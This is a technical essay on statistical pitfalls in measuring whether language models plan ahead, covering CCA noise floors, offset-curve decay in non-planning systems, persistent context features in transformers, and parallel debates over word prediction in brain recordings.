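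Measuring the correlation on held-out data biases it downward. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated datasets with known true correlations in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*. Values from the fitting sample were too high, and cross-validated values were too low by a similar amount. These errors shrank more slowly with sample size when the true correlation was weak. A held-out offset curve will therefore probably fall faster than the real dependence does, because the fitted weights are least accurate where the correlation is lowest.

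In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature, counting the features on both sides, to detect a true correlation of 0.3 reliably and keep the errors in its estimated strength and weights below 10%. With 100 components on each side, that means 10,000 independent samples, or about 195,000 tokens at an autocorrelation of 0.95. An analysis anchored at line breaks would need about 10,000 couplets, and more if many came from the same poems. These figures are for the first canonical pair, and Helmer and colleagues expect later pairs to need more samples.

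Keeping fewer components lowers the correlation that noise alone produces. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten on each side. With 1,000 independent samples, this would reduce the top noise correlation from 0.6 to 0.2. Another reason to keep fewer components is that most of the variability in a network's activations lies in a few dimensions, and the many noisy dimensions left over can produce spuriously high correlations (*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, 2020).

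But discarding components can lower the true correlation as well as the floor, as in the two-unit example. Truncation also doesn't solve every problem with CCA. Kornblith and colleagues tried to match corresponding layers across ten image networks trained from different random starts. SVCCA with a 99% cut-off found the right layer at most 15% of the time, and no cut-off they tried revealed the layer structure.

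A ridge penalty reduces chance correlations more gently, because it leaves CCA less freedom to find accidental matches in low-variance directions. It also adds a setting to tune. As the penalty grows, CCA turns into partial least squares, which maximises covariance instead of correlation and so favours high-variance directions. Helmer and colleagues found that, in small samples, partial least squares gave weights that were consistent from sample to sample but wrong, because they were biased towards the first principal component. Agreement between heavily penalised canonical directions from two halves of the data is therefore weak evidence that they are correct.

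### The cross-document null

The other remedy is to measure the correlation that too little data produces instead of trying to remove it. The researcher pairs the hidden state at step t of one document with the state at step t+k of a different, randomly chosen document, for every t where both states exist. The rest of the procedure stays the same, including the reduction to components and the scoring. Repeating this with new random pairings gives a range of values at each offset, and a real correlation should lie above that range. The researcher should pair documents separately within the training set and within the test set, so that no text appears in both.

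The floor depends on the number of components, the number of pairs and the slow drift of activations within each text. Pairing whole documents preserves all three. Shuffling the pairs token by token would destroy the drift and, in the example above, put the floor near 0.2 when the true floor was closer to 0.8.

Matching positions also keeps any correlation that comes from token position alone, so the top correlation in the null will be close to 1 unless the researcher has already removed the positional signal. The equivalent null for couplets pairs the line break of one couplet with the last word of another couplet with a different rhyme.

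The method needs many documents of similar length, and repeating the whole fit for every offset and every random pairing takes a lot of computation. Random pairing also breaks every link between the two states, including a shared subject, so a persistent topic alone could raise a correlation above this null. Ruling that out requires other controls, such as shuffling the tokens or subtracting each sequence's mean.

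Helmer and colleagues did something similar with brain scans, recomputing the correlations on 1,000 permuted versions of their data. One dataset had 948 people and 100 components each for brain and behaviour, which gives a noise floor of 0.61 by the formula. As the sample grew, the correlations did not clearly separate from those in the permuted data, even though a permutation test on the full sample found a significant association. With 20,000 people from another dataset, the floor is 0.14, and the fitted and cross-validated correlations converged at about 0.5.

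### How the floor shows in an offset curve

With too little data, the curve of canonical correlation against token offset levels off at a high value. The real dependence usually weakens with distance, but the spurious correlation depends only on the number of components and effective samples, so it remains at long offsets. A reader could easily mistake a flat 0.6 at an offset of 200 tokens for evidence of a long-range plan.

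The top correlation produced by noise can increase with offset, because longer offsets leave fewer pairs. A document of 400 tokens has about 400 pairs at short offsets but only 200 at an offset of 200. If that cuts the effective sample from 1,000 to 500, the top noise correlation increases from 0.6 to 0.8. Using the same number of pairs at every offset prevents this.

A large gap between training and held-out correlations is the clearest sign of too little data. Noise with a training correlation of 0.6 will score near zero on new documents, while a real correlation will score about the same on both. An easier check is to repeat the fit with four times as many documents. In the worked example, this would reduce a top correlation caused by noise from 0.6 to 0.31 but would hardly change a strong real one.

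Differences in the floor can also distort comparisons between models. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 CCA results from 31 brain-imaging publications and found that the number of samples per feature alone explained 83% of the variation in the reported correlations. The same could happen with language models. A 99% variance cut-off may keep 100 components in a small model and 300 in a large one. With 3,000 independent samples for each, noise alone would give the small model a top correlation of 0.36 and the large one 0.60, so the large model would appear to compute further ahead.

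## Reading the decay across offsets

Even with unlimited data, an offset curve can start high and decay slowly in a system that does no planning. Some of these systems are simple enough that their curves can be calculated exactly.

### The curve of a linear process

Consider a hidden state that follows the rule

h(t+1) = A h(t) + n(t)

where A is a fixed matrix and n(t) is fresh random noise at each step. Each state depends only on the one before it and the noise. Tegmark (2019), in *Latent Representations of Dynamical Systems*, derives the covariances of this process to predict the motion of ten coupled oscillators. Once the process has settled down, its covariance matrix C no longer changes and satisfies C = A C Aᵀ + Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the noise. Applying the rule k times gives A^k C as the covariance between the state at t+k and the state at t, because the noise added along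 the way is uncorrelated with h(t). Whitening both sides then gives

M(k) = C^(-1/2) A^k C^(1/2)

The canonical correlations at offset k are the singular values of this matrix. In one dimension, A is a single number a, C cancels, and the correlation is a^k. With a = 0.95, the correlations are 0.95, 0.60, 0.36 and 0.08 at offsets of 1, 10, 20 and 50. The correlation of 0.60 ten tokens ahead arises without any foresight, because the process only keeps 95% of its value at each step and adds noise.

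In several dimensions, each correlation still decays exponentially if the process is reversible, meaning that it has the same statistics when run backwards. *Variational approach for learning Markov processes from time series data* points out that almost all real-world processes are irreversible. Their curves can have other shapes. For example, suppose a state stores the last eight inputs, all independent, and moves each one along a slot at every step. At offset k, the two states have 8 − k inputs in common, so CCA returns 8 − k correlations of 1 and k of 0. The mean correlation falls linearly as 1 − k/8. The top correlation stays at 1 up to an offset of 7 and then drops to 0, so states seven steps apart can be perfectly correlated even in a system that only stores its inputs.

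### Long tails from many timescales

A network's hidden state usually contains variables that change at different rates. If the variables are independent and each has its own coefficient a, the canonical correlations at offset k are the values of a^k. The largest correlation comes from the slowest variable, but the mean depends on all of them. If the coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean is the integral of a^k over that range, which is 1/(k+1). At long offsets this is approximately a power law, so doubling the offset roughly halves the mean.

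| Offset | One variable, a = 0.95 | Mean over coefficients from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.005 |

A mixture of variables can produce a long tail without any planning, even though each variable's correlation with its past decays exponentially. The correlations of the fast variables approach zero first, so the slow ones dominate the mean and the curve flattens as the offset grows. A real hidden state has finitely many variables, so its tail must eventually become exponential, but this may happen beyond the longest offset measured.

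Text itself has long-range correlations. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) found that the mutual information between characters in Wikipedia, French text and English magazine articles falls roughly as a power law with distance. They proved that if text comes from a Markov process, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one, the mutual information must fall exponentially or level off at a constant. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) applies the same result to autocorrelations.

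A context-free grammar, which builds a sentence by repeatedly expanding symbols into groups of symbols, can produce dependence that decays as a power law with distance. Two symbols d positions apart typically have a common ancestor about log d levels up the tree. Their dependence falls exponentially with the number of levels, and since an exponential of log d is a power of d, it falls as a power of the distance.

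Lin and Tegmark show that a simplified recurrent network can behave the same way. Each of its memory cells holds a value for a fixed number of steps, then draws a new one that depends on the layer above. If the holding times grow by a constant factor from layer to layer, the network has the same tree structure as the grammar and the same power-law decay, although no cell represents anything in the future. They also trained a three-layer LSTM on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. Mutual information in the text it generated also fell roughly as a power law, but was lower at long distances than in Wikipedia.

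### Predictive information

For Gaussian variables, the canonical correlations determine the mutual information between the earlier and later states:

I = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²)

The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The formula is a sum because CCA leaves each canonical variable correlated only with its partner on the other side. For the process with a = 0.95, the information is 1.16, 0.22, 0.07 and 0.003 nats at offsets of 1, 10, 20 and 50. When ρ is small, the information is close to ρ²/2, so a tail that is visible on a plot of correlations may represent very little information.

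Predictive information is the mutual information between a signal's past and future. *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis (2019)* defines it for two consecutive windows of equal length. Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013) point out in *Predictive information in a sensory population* that it depends on the structure of the world, not on what a brain computes. Hourly temperature readings, for example, contain predictive information because the weather changes slowly, even though nothing is making predictions.

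Engineers and statisticians have long used CCA between past and future to recover the state of a linear system from incomplete measurements. *A Network of Biologically Inspired Rectified Spectral Units (ReSUs) Learns Hierarchical Features* (Qin, Pughe-Sanford and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the researcher sees only one noisy number per step. The researcher collects the most recent measurements into one vector and the next few into another, then runs CCA on the two. The canonical directions for the past vector give estimates of the hidden state variables. In principle, the number of non-zero correlations is the number of state variables, though *What do we mean by the dimensionality of behavior?* (2020) notes that in some processes this number grows with the length of the window.

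*Using Subspace Algorithms for the Estimation of Linear State Space Models (2025)* explains that a method Larimore proposed in 1983 then estimates the system's equations by least squares. *A Robust Probabilistic Approach to Stochastic Subspace Identification (2023)* covers a similar procedure for vibrating mechanical structures. A high canonical correlation here means that past measurements reveal the structure's present state, which affects its later motion.

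The most predictive direction may simply be the best estimate of something in the present. Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2007), in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*, analyse a slowly varying Gaussian signal hidden in noise. The only feature of the past that helps to predict the future is an average that gives recent values more weight, and this average is also the best estimate of the signal's current value.

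Qin and colleagues found something similar when they scanned natural images along straight lines. These scans contain stretches of nearly constant contrast separated by edges. The first canonical direction was essentially a smoothed version of the recent input, which captured the correlations that persist within each stretch.

### A variable held for eight tokens

Suppose that a text consists of phrases of exactly eight tokens. The hidden state contains a variable z, with mean 0 and variance 1, that stays constant within a phrase and takes a new independent value at the start of the next. Everything else in the state is independent from one token to the next. If the researcher pools all positions, tokens t and t+k fall in the same phrase for 8 − k of every 8 starting positions. The product of the two values of z averages 1 for those pairs and 0 for the others, so

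ρ(k) = 1 − k/8 for k up to 8, and 0 after that

The correlation is 0.875 at an offset of 1, 0.5 at 4 and 0 from 8 onwards.

Two networks with such a variable can have identical offset curves even if only one of them plans. The first plans by choosing the last word of each phrase at the first token, keeping a representation of it in z and steering the intervening words towards it. The second only remembers the topic of the phrase, which it reads from the first token and keeps in z until the phrase ends. Collecting more text or summarizing the correlations differently would not distinguish the two networks.

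For systems that stay in one region for a while before moving to another, Ding (*Local Koopman modes of saddle-point diffusions*, 2026) interprets the canonical correlation as roughly the fraction of trajectories starting in a region that are still there after the lag. In the eight-token example, this is the fraction of pairs for which the phrase has not yet ended.

The curve's shape depends on how phrase lengths vary. If each token has a 5% chance of ending the phrase, z lasts k steps with probability 0.95^k. The curve then exactly matches that of the one-dimensional linear process, so you can't tell from it whether a variable fades gradually or stays fixed until something replaces it.

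The Gaussian formula for information also fails if z is a yes-or-no variable. At an offset of 1, it gives 1.05 bits, more than the one bit that z can hold. The correct value is 0.66 bits.

### Prediction and memory give the same number

A correlation of 0.5 at an offset of 4 could equally well reflect prediction or memory, because swapping the earlier and later activations only transposes M, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

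The eight-slot memory stores only the last eight tokens. A second network could fix its next eight tokens in advance and store only those. In both networks, states k steps apart have 8 − k tokens in common, so CCA returns the same correlations whether the network stores the past or the future.

The canonical directions on the two sides can still differ. In Tegmark's example, an orange at rest is more useful for predicting the future than a pencil balanced on its tip, because the orange will stay put while the pencil will fall in an unpredictable direction. The pencil is more useful for inferring the past, because it must have been at least as well balanced before. Different directions on the two sides suggest that the process is irreversible, but a stored memory and a stored plan can both be irreversible.

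Tegmark also proves that any two correlated vectors can be written as a shared signal plus noise that is uncorrelated between them. So a canonical correlation is always compatible with a common source, such as an earlier word that both positions attend to.

In a transformer, memory is usually a more likely explanation than prediction for correlation at long offsets, because training rewards the network for using attention to retrieve information from earlier positions when it predicts the next token. Representing a distant future token is harder, and it helps only if that token is predictable or the network can make it more likely to appear.

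In the retina, dependence over time mostly reflects the input. Palmer and colleagues recorded groups of cells in a salamander retina and measured the mutual information between their activity at one moment and a short time later. With naturalistic underwater films, the dependence lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. With random checkerboards it disappeared within a few frames, and with a single moving bar it was in between. Internal dynamics could have made the activity predictable even without predictable input, but this did not seem to happen.

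### Pooled and anchored curves

The gradual decline in the eight-token example comes entirely from pooling, because z stays constant within each phrase. If t is anchored at the first token of each phrase, the correlation is 1 at offsets of 1 to 7 and 0 at 8. The anchored curve therefore shows when z changes. Cagnetta and Acevedo found comparable drops at lags of 2, 4 and 8 in a transformer trained on artificial hierarchical data. Even with anchoring, though, the planned word and the remembered topic give the same curve.

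Anchoring is more useful when a network plans only at particular events. Suppose a transformer chooses a rhyme at each line break and uses it eight tokens later, when attention at the end of the line retrieves it from the line break. The states in between may contain no trace of the rhyme. A curve anchored at line breaks would then be near zero at offsets of 1 to 7 and peak at 8. If line breaks make up 5% of positions, as in the earlier example, pooling would shrink even a perfect match to 0.05, and slow variables or the noise floor could easily hide a peak that small.

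A peak at a longer offset is more informative than a slow decay, because a persistent variable produces its highest correlation at the shortest offset. The evidence would be stronger if the peak moved with the rhyme word in lines of different lengths, but even that would not prove that the model plans the rhyme. In the couplet about the carrot, the model could attend to "grab it" at both the line break and the end of the second line, which would produce the same peak without a plan.

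A late peak would have a different explanation in a recurrent network that generates its own text. Everything the network carries forward passes through each state in turn, so the full state eight steps after the line break cannot contain more information about the line break than the full state after seven steps. The linear correlation can still rise if the network converts that information from a non-linear code to a linear one.

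Pooling can also combine positions where different directions matter. *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* criticizes fitting a single CCA to a whole non-linear system for this reason, and fits separate directions for different regions. It also applies CCA to the differences between nearby states, which removes any constant term.

Taking differences to remove slowly changing topics from an offset curve can make a remembered topic look like planning. In the eight-token example, the difference between neighbouring values of z is zero except where one phrase ends and the next begins. The change into a phrase and the change out of it both contain that phrase's value of z, with opposite signs. CCA discards the sign, so it returns 0.5 at an offset of 8 and zero at every other offset, which would look like a plan carried out eight tokens later.

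### What a fast decay leaves open

An offset curve measures how long linear dependence lasts. For a variable with a = 0.95, the correlation falls to about 37% of its starting value after 19.5 tokens.

A fast decay is only weak evidence against planning, partly because the later state may encode a plan non-linearly. Suppose the earlier state contains a planned choice p, equal to +1 or −1, and a feature of the intervening text, c, is also +1 or −1 at random. The later state contains c and the product pc. Multiplying the two gives p, so the later state holds the entire plan. But p is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of c and pc, so the canonical correlation is zero. Measures of mutual information can in principle detect such a code.

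Plans may also be rare, or a transformer may store a plan at one position and use it only later. The low correlations that Morcos and colleagues found between distant LSTM states are therefore not evidence that those networks never prepared for later words.

### Comparing the state with earlier and later inputs

A researcher can help distinguish memory from prediction by replacing one of the two hidden states with the network's input. The researcher correlates the hidden state at t with the input at t+k, and separately with the input at t−k, then compares the two curves as k varies.

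Palmer and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the moving bar, again using mutual information. The cells' activity was most informative about where the bar had been roughly 80 milliseconds earlier, which reflects the delay in the retina's response. It also carried information about the bar's future position. They noted that this was consistent with the persistence of the bar's motion, so it did not by itself require a special predictive mechanism.

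In the eight-token example, comparing correlations with later and earlier inputs separates the two networks. The figures here assume that the planned word appears only in the last token of its phrase and the topic only in the first, ignoring any weaker traces in the other tokens. For the network that plans, one in every eight pooled pairs matches z with the word it represents, so the correlation is 0.125 with inputs 1 to 7 tokens later and zero with earlier inputs. For the network that remembers the topic, these values are reversed. Anchoring at the fourth token of each phrase raises the correlation to 1, with the input four tokens later for the planning network and three tokens earlier for the remembering network.

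Real text will rarely give such a clean result, because words related to a topic usually occur throughout a passage and raise both curves. If the inputs themselves follow the linear process with a = 0.95, a network that only copies its current input has a correlation of 0.95^k with the inputs k steps earlier or later. A high correlation with later inputs therefore has to be compared with how well the earlier inputs alone predict them.

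The comparison should also start at t+2, since training directly rewards a language model for predicting the token at t+1. Like the offset curve, it should use text the model generated.

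## Persistent context and predictable text

Collecting more documents lowers the noise floor, but two other sources of correlation remain. Networks keep encoding some facts about a passage for many tokens, and later tokens in a text are statistically related to earlier ones.

### The trace and the whole matrix

The autocorrelation that Cagnetta and Acevedo use to study persistence draws on less of the data than CCA does. Their measure adds up only the diagonal entries of Sxy, the matrix of covariances between the earlier and later activations. This sum is the trace of the matrix, which they divide by the overall size of the activations:

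c = tr(Sxy) / √(tr Sxx × tr Syy)

CCA uses every entry of Sxy, after whitening. If a network stores a variable along the first axis of its activation space at step t and along the second at step t+k, c is 0 but the canonical correlation is 1. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a network need not write a variable in the same direction at every position. They suggest comparing the trace with the whole matrix to find out how much of the persistence lies in fixed directions.

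The top canonical correlation is always at least the size of c. With M as the whitened matrix, tr(Sxy) equals tr(Sxx^(1/2) M Syy^(1/2)), which is at most the largest singular value of M times √(tr Sxx × tr Syy). A slow tail in c therefore implies a tail at least as high in the top canonical correlation, provided the researcher prepares the activations the same way and keeps all the components.

### Artificial sentences with known structure

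In real text nobody knows exactly which variables a network should track, so Cagnetta and Acevedo began with artificial sentences of 32 tokens. A root symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. Every level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol has eight possible expansions. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a sentence to all 31 hidden symbols that generated it. Each hidden symbol produces a block of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens, depending on its level.

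They trained a five-layer transformer on about 268 million of these sentences until its predictions were almost as good as the rules allow. They then regressed its activations on all 63 symbols in the tree, hidden and visible, to find out which symbols each position encoded.

The symbols that lasted longest mostly summarized text the network had already processed. At token 24, the symbol for tokens 17 to 24 accounted for 90% of the variance in layer 3. It still accounted for 79% at token 25, then fell to 2.6% by token 31. This symbol is also useful for predicting tokens 25 to 32, because both blocks come from the same parent symbol.

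Persistent symbols also accounted for most of the autocorrelation. With token 31 as the reference point, symbols encoded in the same direction at both positions accounted for 54–67% of layer 3's autocorrelation at lags of 1 to 3 and 86–92% at lags of 4 to 7. The autocorrelation dropped by a factor of 24 between lags 7 and 8, where the earlier position falls before the end of the block.

Content about upcoming tokens had much less effect on the curve. The last layer represented upcoming tokens most explicitly. At token 30, the symbol for the unread pair accounted for 51% of the variance, compared with 8% for the pair just completed. Yet this layer had one of the weakest autocorrelation curves on the trace measure, peaking at about a tenth of layer 3's. CCA might have found more correlation, since it can match content that changes direction between positions. These results come from one set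 of rules and one training run.

The steps in the curve appeared one at a time during training, as the network learned the symbols for longer and longer blocks. An offset curve that grows during training may therefore show only that the network has learned more about the structure of its text.

### The flat curve of an untrained network

Even before training, the same network had a positive autocorrelation that did not depend on the lag. It rose from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4, far above the noise floor.

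Attention caused this. With random weights, each position attends almost equally to everything before it, so each layer adds roughly an average of the text so far. Two positions in the same sentence share most of that average. By the first checkpoint, training had removed this component, leaving a level of about 0.001.

The effect could be much larger in CCA. Suppose that the tokens are completely independent and that a weighted sum of the activations isolates the running average. The average over the first t tokens and the average over the first t+k tokens then have a correlation of

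ρ = √(t / (t + k))

At t = 100, this correlation is 0.95 for an offset of 10, 0.82 for an offset of 50 and 0.71 for an offset of 100. An untrained network reading random tokens could therefore produce a slowly falling curve that looks like strong evidence of long-range computation. The trace measure stays low because the running average makes up only a small part of the activations, but CCA does not weight directions by their variance.

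### Persistence in five language models

Cagnetta and Acevedo then measured autocorrelation in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. They used 500 samples each from WikiText and The Pile, two collections of English text, and compared the last token of each sample with earlier ones. In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation disappeared within a few tokens. It grew with depth in every model, and the deepest layers had a flat tail that lasted for the whole sample.

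They looked for persistent variables in these models using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a small number of active features chosen from a large set. They defined a feature's persistence as the number of consecutive tokens on which it stays active. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean persistence of the 1,000 most active features grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. Across the layers of each model, mean persistence correlated with total autocorrelation, with coefficients from 0.59 to 0.92. These correlations alone are weak evidence that one quantity explains the other, because both rise with depth and any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across layers.

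Runs of about two tokens also cannot explain a tail that spans the sample. To find its source, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the positions of the recorded activations within each sequence. This preserved how often each feature was active but destroyed the order. The autocorrelation no longer fell with lag, but its level still increased with depth. Average persistence dropped to between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens.

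The remaining level equals the squared length of the sequence's mean activation, apart from a small correction. It reflects content shared across the whole passage, such as its subject or style. Subtracting each sequence's mean removed the flat tail. The autocorrelation left after subtraction grew through the first half of the network and then levelled off, so the growth in the deepest layers came largely from passage-wide content. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, it also tracked mean persistence more closely than it had before the subtraction.

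A researcher can apply both controls to an offset curve, but subtracting the sequence mean would remove a plan that lasts the whole passage, along with the topic. The mean also need not be an artefact, according to Cagnetta and Acevedo.

The mean also includes activations from after step t, so subtracting it puts information about later steps into the earlier state. For a sequence of T independent states, this subtraction gives every pair of positions a correlation of −1/(T − 1). CCA drops the sign, so the result would be about 0.05 for a block of 20 tokens and 0.005 for one of 200. Subtracting the mean of only the states before step t avoids this problem, although this running mean is noisy near the start of a text.

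### Removing persistent features

Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed persistent features from the recorded activations of a deep layer and recalculated the autocorrelation. For each of the 500 longest stretches over which a feature stayed active, they removed the feature at every token except the last, which served as the reference point. As a control, they removed a feature that was active at the start of the stretch but did not persist. The table gives the percentage change in autocorrelation on The Pile.

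| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | Non-persistent control | One persistent feature, reference one token after the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9 | −7.5 | −58.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2 | −6.2 | −53.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | −12.2 | −18.0 | −43.7 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | −4.4 | −5.6 | −68.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
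| Qwen3-8B | −6.8 | −20.3 | −65.8 | −0.2 | −4.2 |

The control is weaker than it looks, partly because it removed only about a quarter as much of the activation. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, the control feature typically made up 0.29% of the activation's squared length, compared with 1.2% for the persistent feature. Removing a feature also changes the dot product by the feature's strength at the earlier token times its strength at the reference token. Removing a feature that is inactive at the reference token will therefore change the dot product very little, however strong the feature is at the earlier token.

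The experiment shows how the measured correlation divides among features. In most models, single features each account for a few per cent of it, and removing all of them still leaves 32–56% of the autocorrelation, partly because sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. The experiment also doesn't test whether later computation uses the persistent features, because it edits recorded activations without running the network again.

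### Position and extreme activations

Subtracting each token position's mean removes any constant positional signal, but position can also determine what a state encodes. In layer 1 of the network trained on artificial sentences, states at odd positions encoded mainly the current token, while those at even positions encoded mainly the hidden symbol for the pair just completed. A CCA that pools all positions has to fit one set of weights to both kinds of state, so this alternation alone may make its curve rise and fall every two tokens.

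Position within a line or sentence causes a similar problem. If every line of a poem has eight tokens and the hidden state tracks the place in the line as a point moving around a circle, CCA will return a correlation of 1 at every offset, including the one that reaches the rhyme. If lines start at different places in different documents, subtracting a mean for each document position won't remove this signal. The researcher has to subtract a mean for each position in the line, or compare only pairs that start at the same position.

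A few tokens also have activation norms ten to a hundred times larger than the rest. The first token of every sample is one of them, so Cagnetta and Acevedo do not interpret the drop in their curves at the longest lags, where the earlier position is the first token. Qwen3-8B sometimes had a second extreme token, often a digit. Cagnetta and Acevedo clipped extreme values to limit their influence, and the curves for Gemma 2 9B were much the same without clipping. In CCA, a handful of such tokens could determine the first canonical direction, so excluding them from both the earlier and later positions is safest.

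### Brain signals that match upcoming words

A network's later activations depend on later tokens, which are partly predictable from earlier ones. An earlier state that only records the word "Sherlock" will therefore correlate with a later state that records "Holmes".

Neuroscientists have tested this explanation directly while debating whether brain recordings of people listening to stories show word prediction. They used regression instead of CCA, but their question is similar to the one an offset curve raises.

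In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues used electrodes on the brains of nine people with epilepsy to record neural activity while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They represented each word with a static embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the word occurs. For each electrode and each time relative to the start of a word, they fitted a linear regression from the word's embedding to the brain signal and tested it on held-out words. The regression's accuracy, averaged over 160 electrodes, was above chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. They concluded that the brain continuously predicts upcoming words.

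Two checks tested simpler explanations for the correlation. The first gave every occurrence of a word its own randomly chosen vector, and the correlation fell to around zero. Like pairing hidden states from different documents, this randomization also destroys the relationships between neighbouring words, so it cannot rule out those relationships as the cause. The second check removed information about the previous word's embedding, and the early correlation remained.

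When GPT-2, an early language model, guessed the next word wrong, the brain signal before that word matched GPT-2's guess better than it matched the actual word. This may not be the stronger evidence of prediction it appears to be, because GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, and a brain that represented only those words could also match the guess better.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms*, studied words further ahead, using functional MRI, which measures slow changes in blood flow, from 304 people who each listened to about 70 minutes of stories. The researchers first predicted the brain signal from GPT-2's activations for the current word, then added the activations for a window of seven later words. This improved the match to brain activity most, by 23%, when the window ended eight words ahead.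 Adding random vectors produced no gain. Frontal areas tended to match words further ahead than temporal areas did. The researchers interpret these results as long-range prediction by the brain.

### Running the analysis on something that cannot predict

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether relationships within the text could produce the findings of Goldstein and colleagues. They first repeated the analysis on two datasets of magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. In one, three people each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, about 86,000 words. The other had 27 people and about 7,700 words.

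Embeddings again predicted brain activity before the word began, even when each word's embedding was only a fixed random vector. In the Sherlock Holmes data, embeddings also matched brain activity before word onset 17–46% better, depending on the listener, for words that GPT-2 guessed correctly. Both results had served as evidence that the brain predicts.

Schönmann and colleagues then replaced the brain signal with two signals that cannot make predictions. One was the static embedding of the word the listener was hearing at each moment, and the other was the sound of that word, summarized by its average loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, the embedding of an upcoming word predicted both signals before the word began, and did so better when the word was predictable. They found the same pattern in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

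The data from the 27 listeners strengthen the case. The listeners heard stories in computer-generated speech, and predictable words had no advantage in either the brain signal or the sound, as one would expect if the brain signal reflects the stimulus. But this dataset was also much smaller per person and had cruder sound measurements, so it is limited evidence.

Common corrections did not solve the problem. Deleting every repeated word pair cut the Sherlock Holmes data almost in half, to 43,670 words, but random word vectors still predicted earlier sounds. Regressing each word's embedding on the previous word's and keeping only the residual stopped embeddings from predicting earlier embeddings, but the residual still predicted earlier sounds.

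A linear correction removes only the relationships that are linear in the variables it uses. For example, suppose the previous word's embedding is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the previous word's loudness is the square of its embedding, and the next word's embedding equals that loudness. The two embeddings are uncorrelated, so regressing one on the other removes nothing, but the next word's embedding still predicts the previous word's loudness perfectly.

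Azizpour, Westner and colleagues partly disagreed about the cause in *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2025). They used the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and the podcast data, but regressed out the eight previous words instead of one. The early correlation survived, so they argued that similarity between neighbouring embeddings could not explain it. That conclusion seems too strong, because the results for sound show that correlation can survive this kind of correction without any prediction.

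Their other tests are also evidence against the original interpretation. A regression fitted about 300 milliseconds after a word began worked only just before the word, accounting for at most 400 milliseconds of the early signal. The brain activity before a word was therefore mostly unlike the activity that the word itself produced. This does not exclude a prediction held in a different form. CCA would also fail to distinguish such a prediction, because it fits separate weights to each side.

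Azizpour and colleagues also tried to reproduce the long-range result with these faster recordings. Adding the next word's embedding improved the match only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, roughly when people heard the next word. Adding previous words helped immediately, which suggests persistence. Azizpour and colleagues attribute the earlier finding to functional MRI's slow sampling, because Caucheteux and colleagues averaged embeddings over 1.5-second intervals that covered about eight words each. The gain in the earlier study also peaked at a distance of about eight words, though this may be a coincidence.

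Brains may still predict words, and Schönmann and colleagues say that much other evidence suggests they do. They propose using the predictability of the stimulus as a benchmark and counting only brain correlations above it as evidence of prediction. The correlations in their own MEG recordings did not exceed it, but noise in MEG lowers every correlation. In a commentary on their study, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) accepts the criticism and calls for experiments that test causes.

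### Baselines for a language model

The same control is easier to apply to language models, because their activations contain no measurement noise. The researcher replaces the earlier hidden state with something that cannot plan, then repeats the whole offset analysis with the same texts, the same split between training and test documents, the same number of components and the same summary.

The simplest baseline replaces the hidden state at step t with the static embedding of that step's token, taken from the network's input layer. But this embedding represents only one token, while the hidden state can include information from all the text so far. A fairer baseline adds averages of the static embeddings over, for example, the last 10 and the last 100 tokens. These averages can represent a topic without any computation about the future.

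A network with the same design but random weights is another useful baseline because it reproduces the correlation that comes from averaging attention and from position. It also guards against overinterpreting results from a large activation space. The artificial sentences have only 32 possible first tokens and 256 possible opening pairs, but each activation has 768 numbers. As Cagnetta and Acevedo point out, a random layer that keeps these openings distinct therefore makes all their properties linearly readable.

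If the trained network's curve is no higher than these baselines, it provides no evidence of computation beyond persistence and predictable text. A higher curve shows that training made something about later activations easier to read from the hidden state. This could be a plan or a better representation of the current topic or grammar.

Another trained language model would not be a suitable baseline, because it also predicts. Schönmann and colleagues included GPT-2's activations in their analysis of embeddings but noted that these activations were not a passive control for this reason.

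### The information in a hidden state

A transformer's hidden state at step t is a fixed function of the tokens up to t. If Y is anything that happens later, the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, gives

I(hidden state; Y) ≤ I(tokens so far; Y)

where I is mutual information. Processing the tokens can discard information about the future but cannot add any. This remains true when the network writes the text itself, because the random draws that select later tokens have not yet happened.

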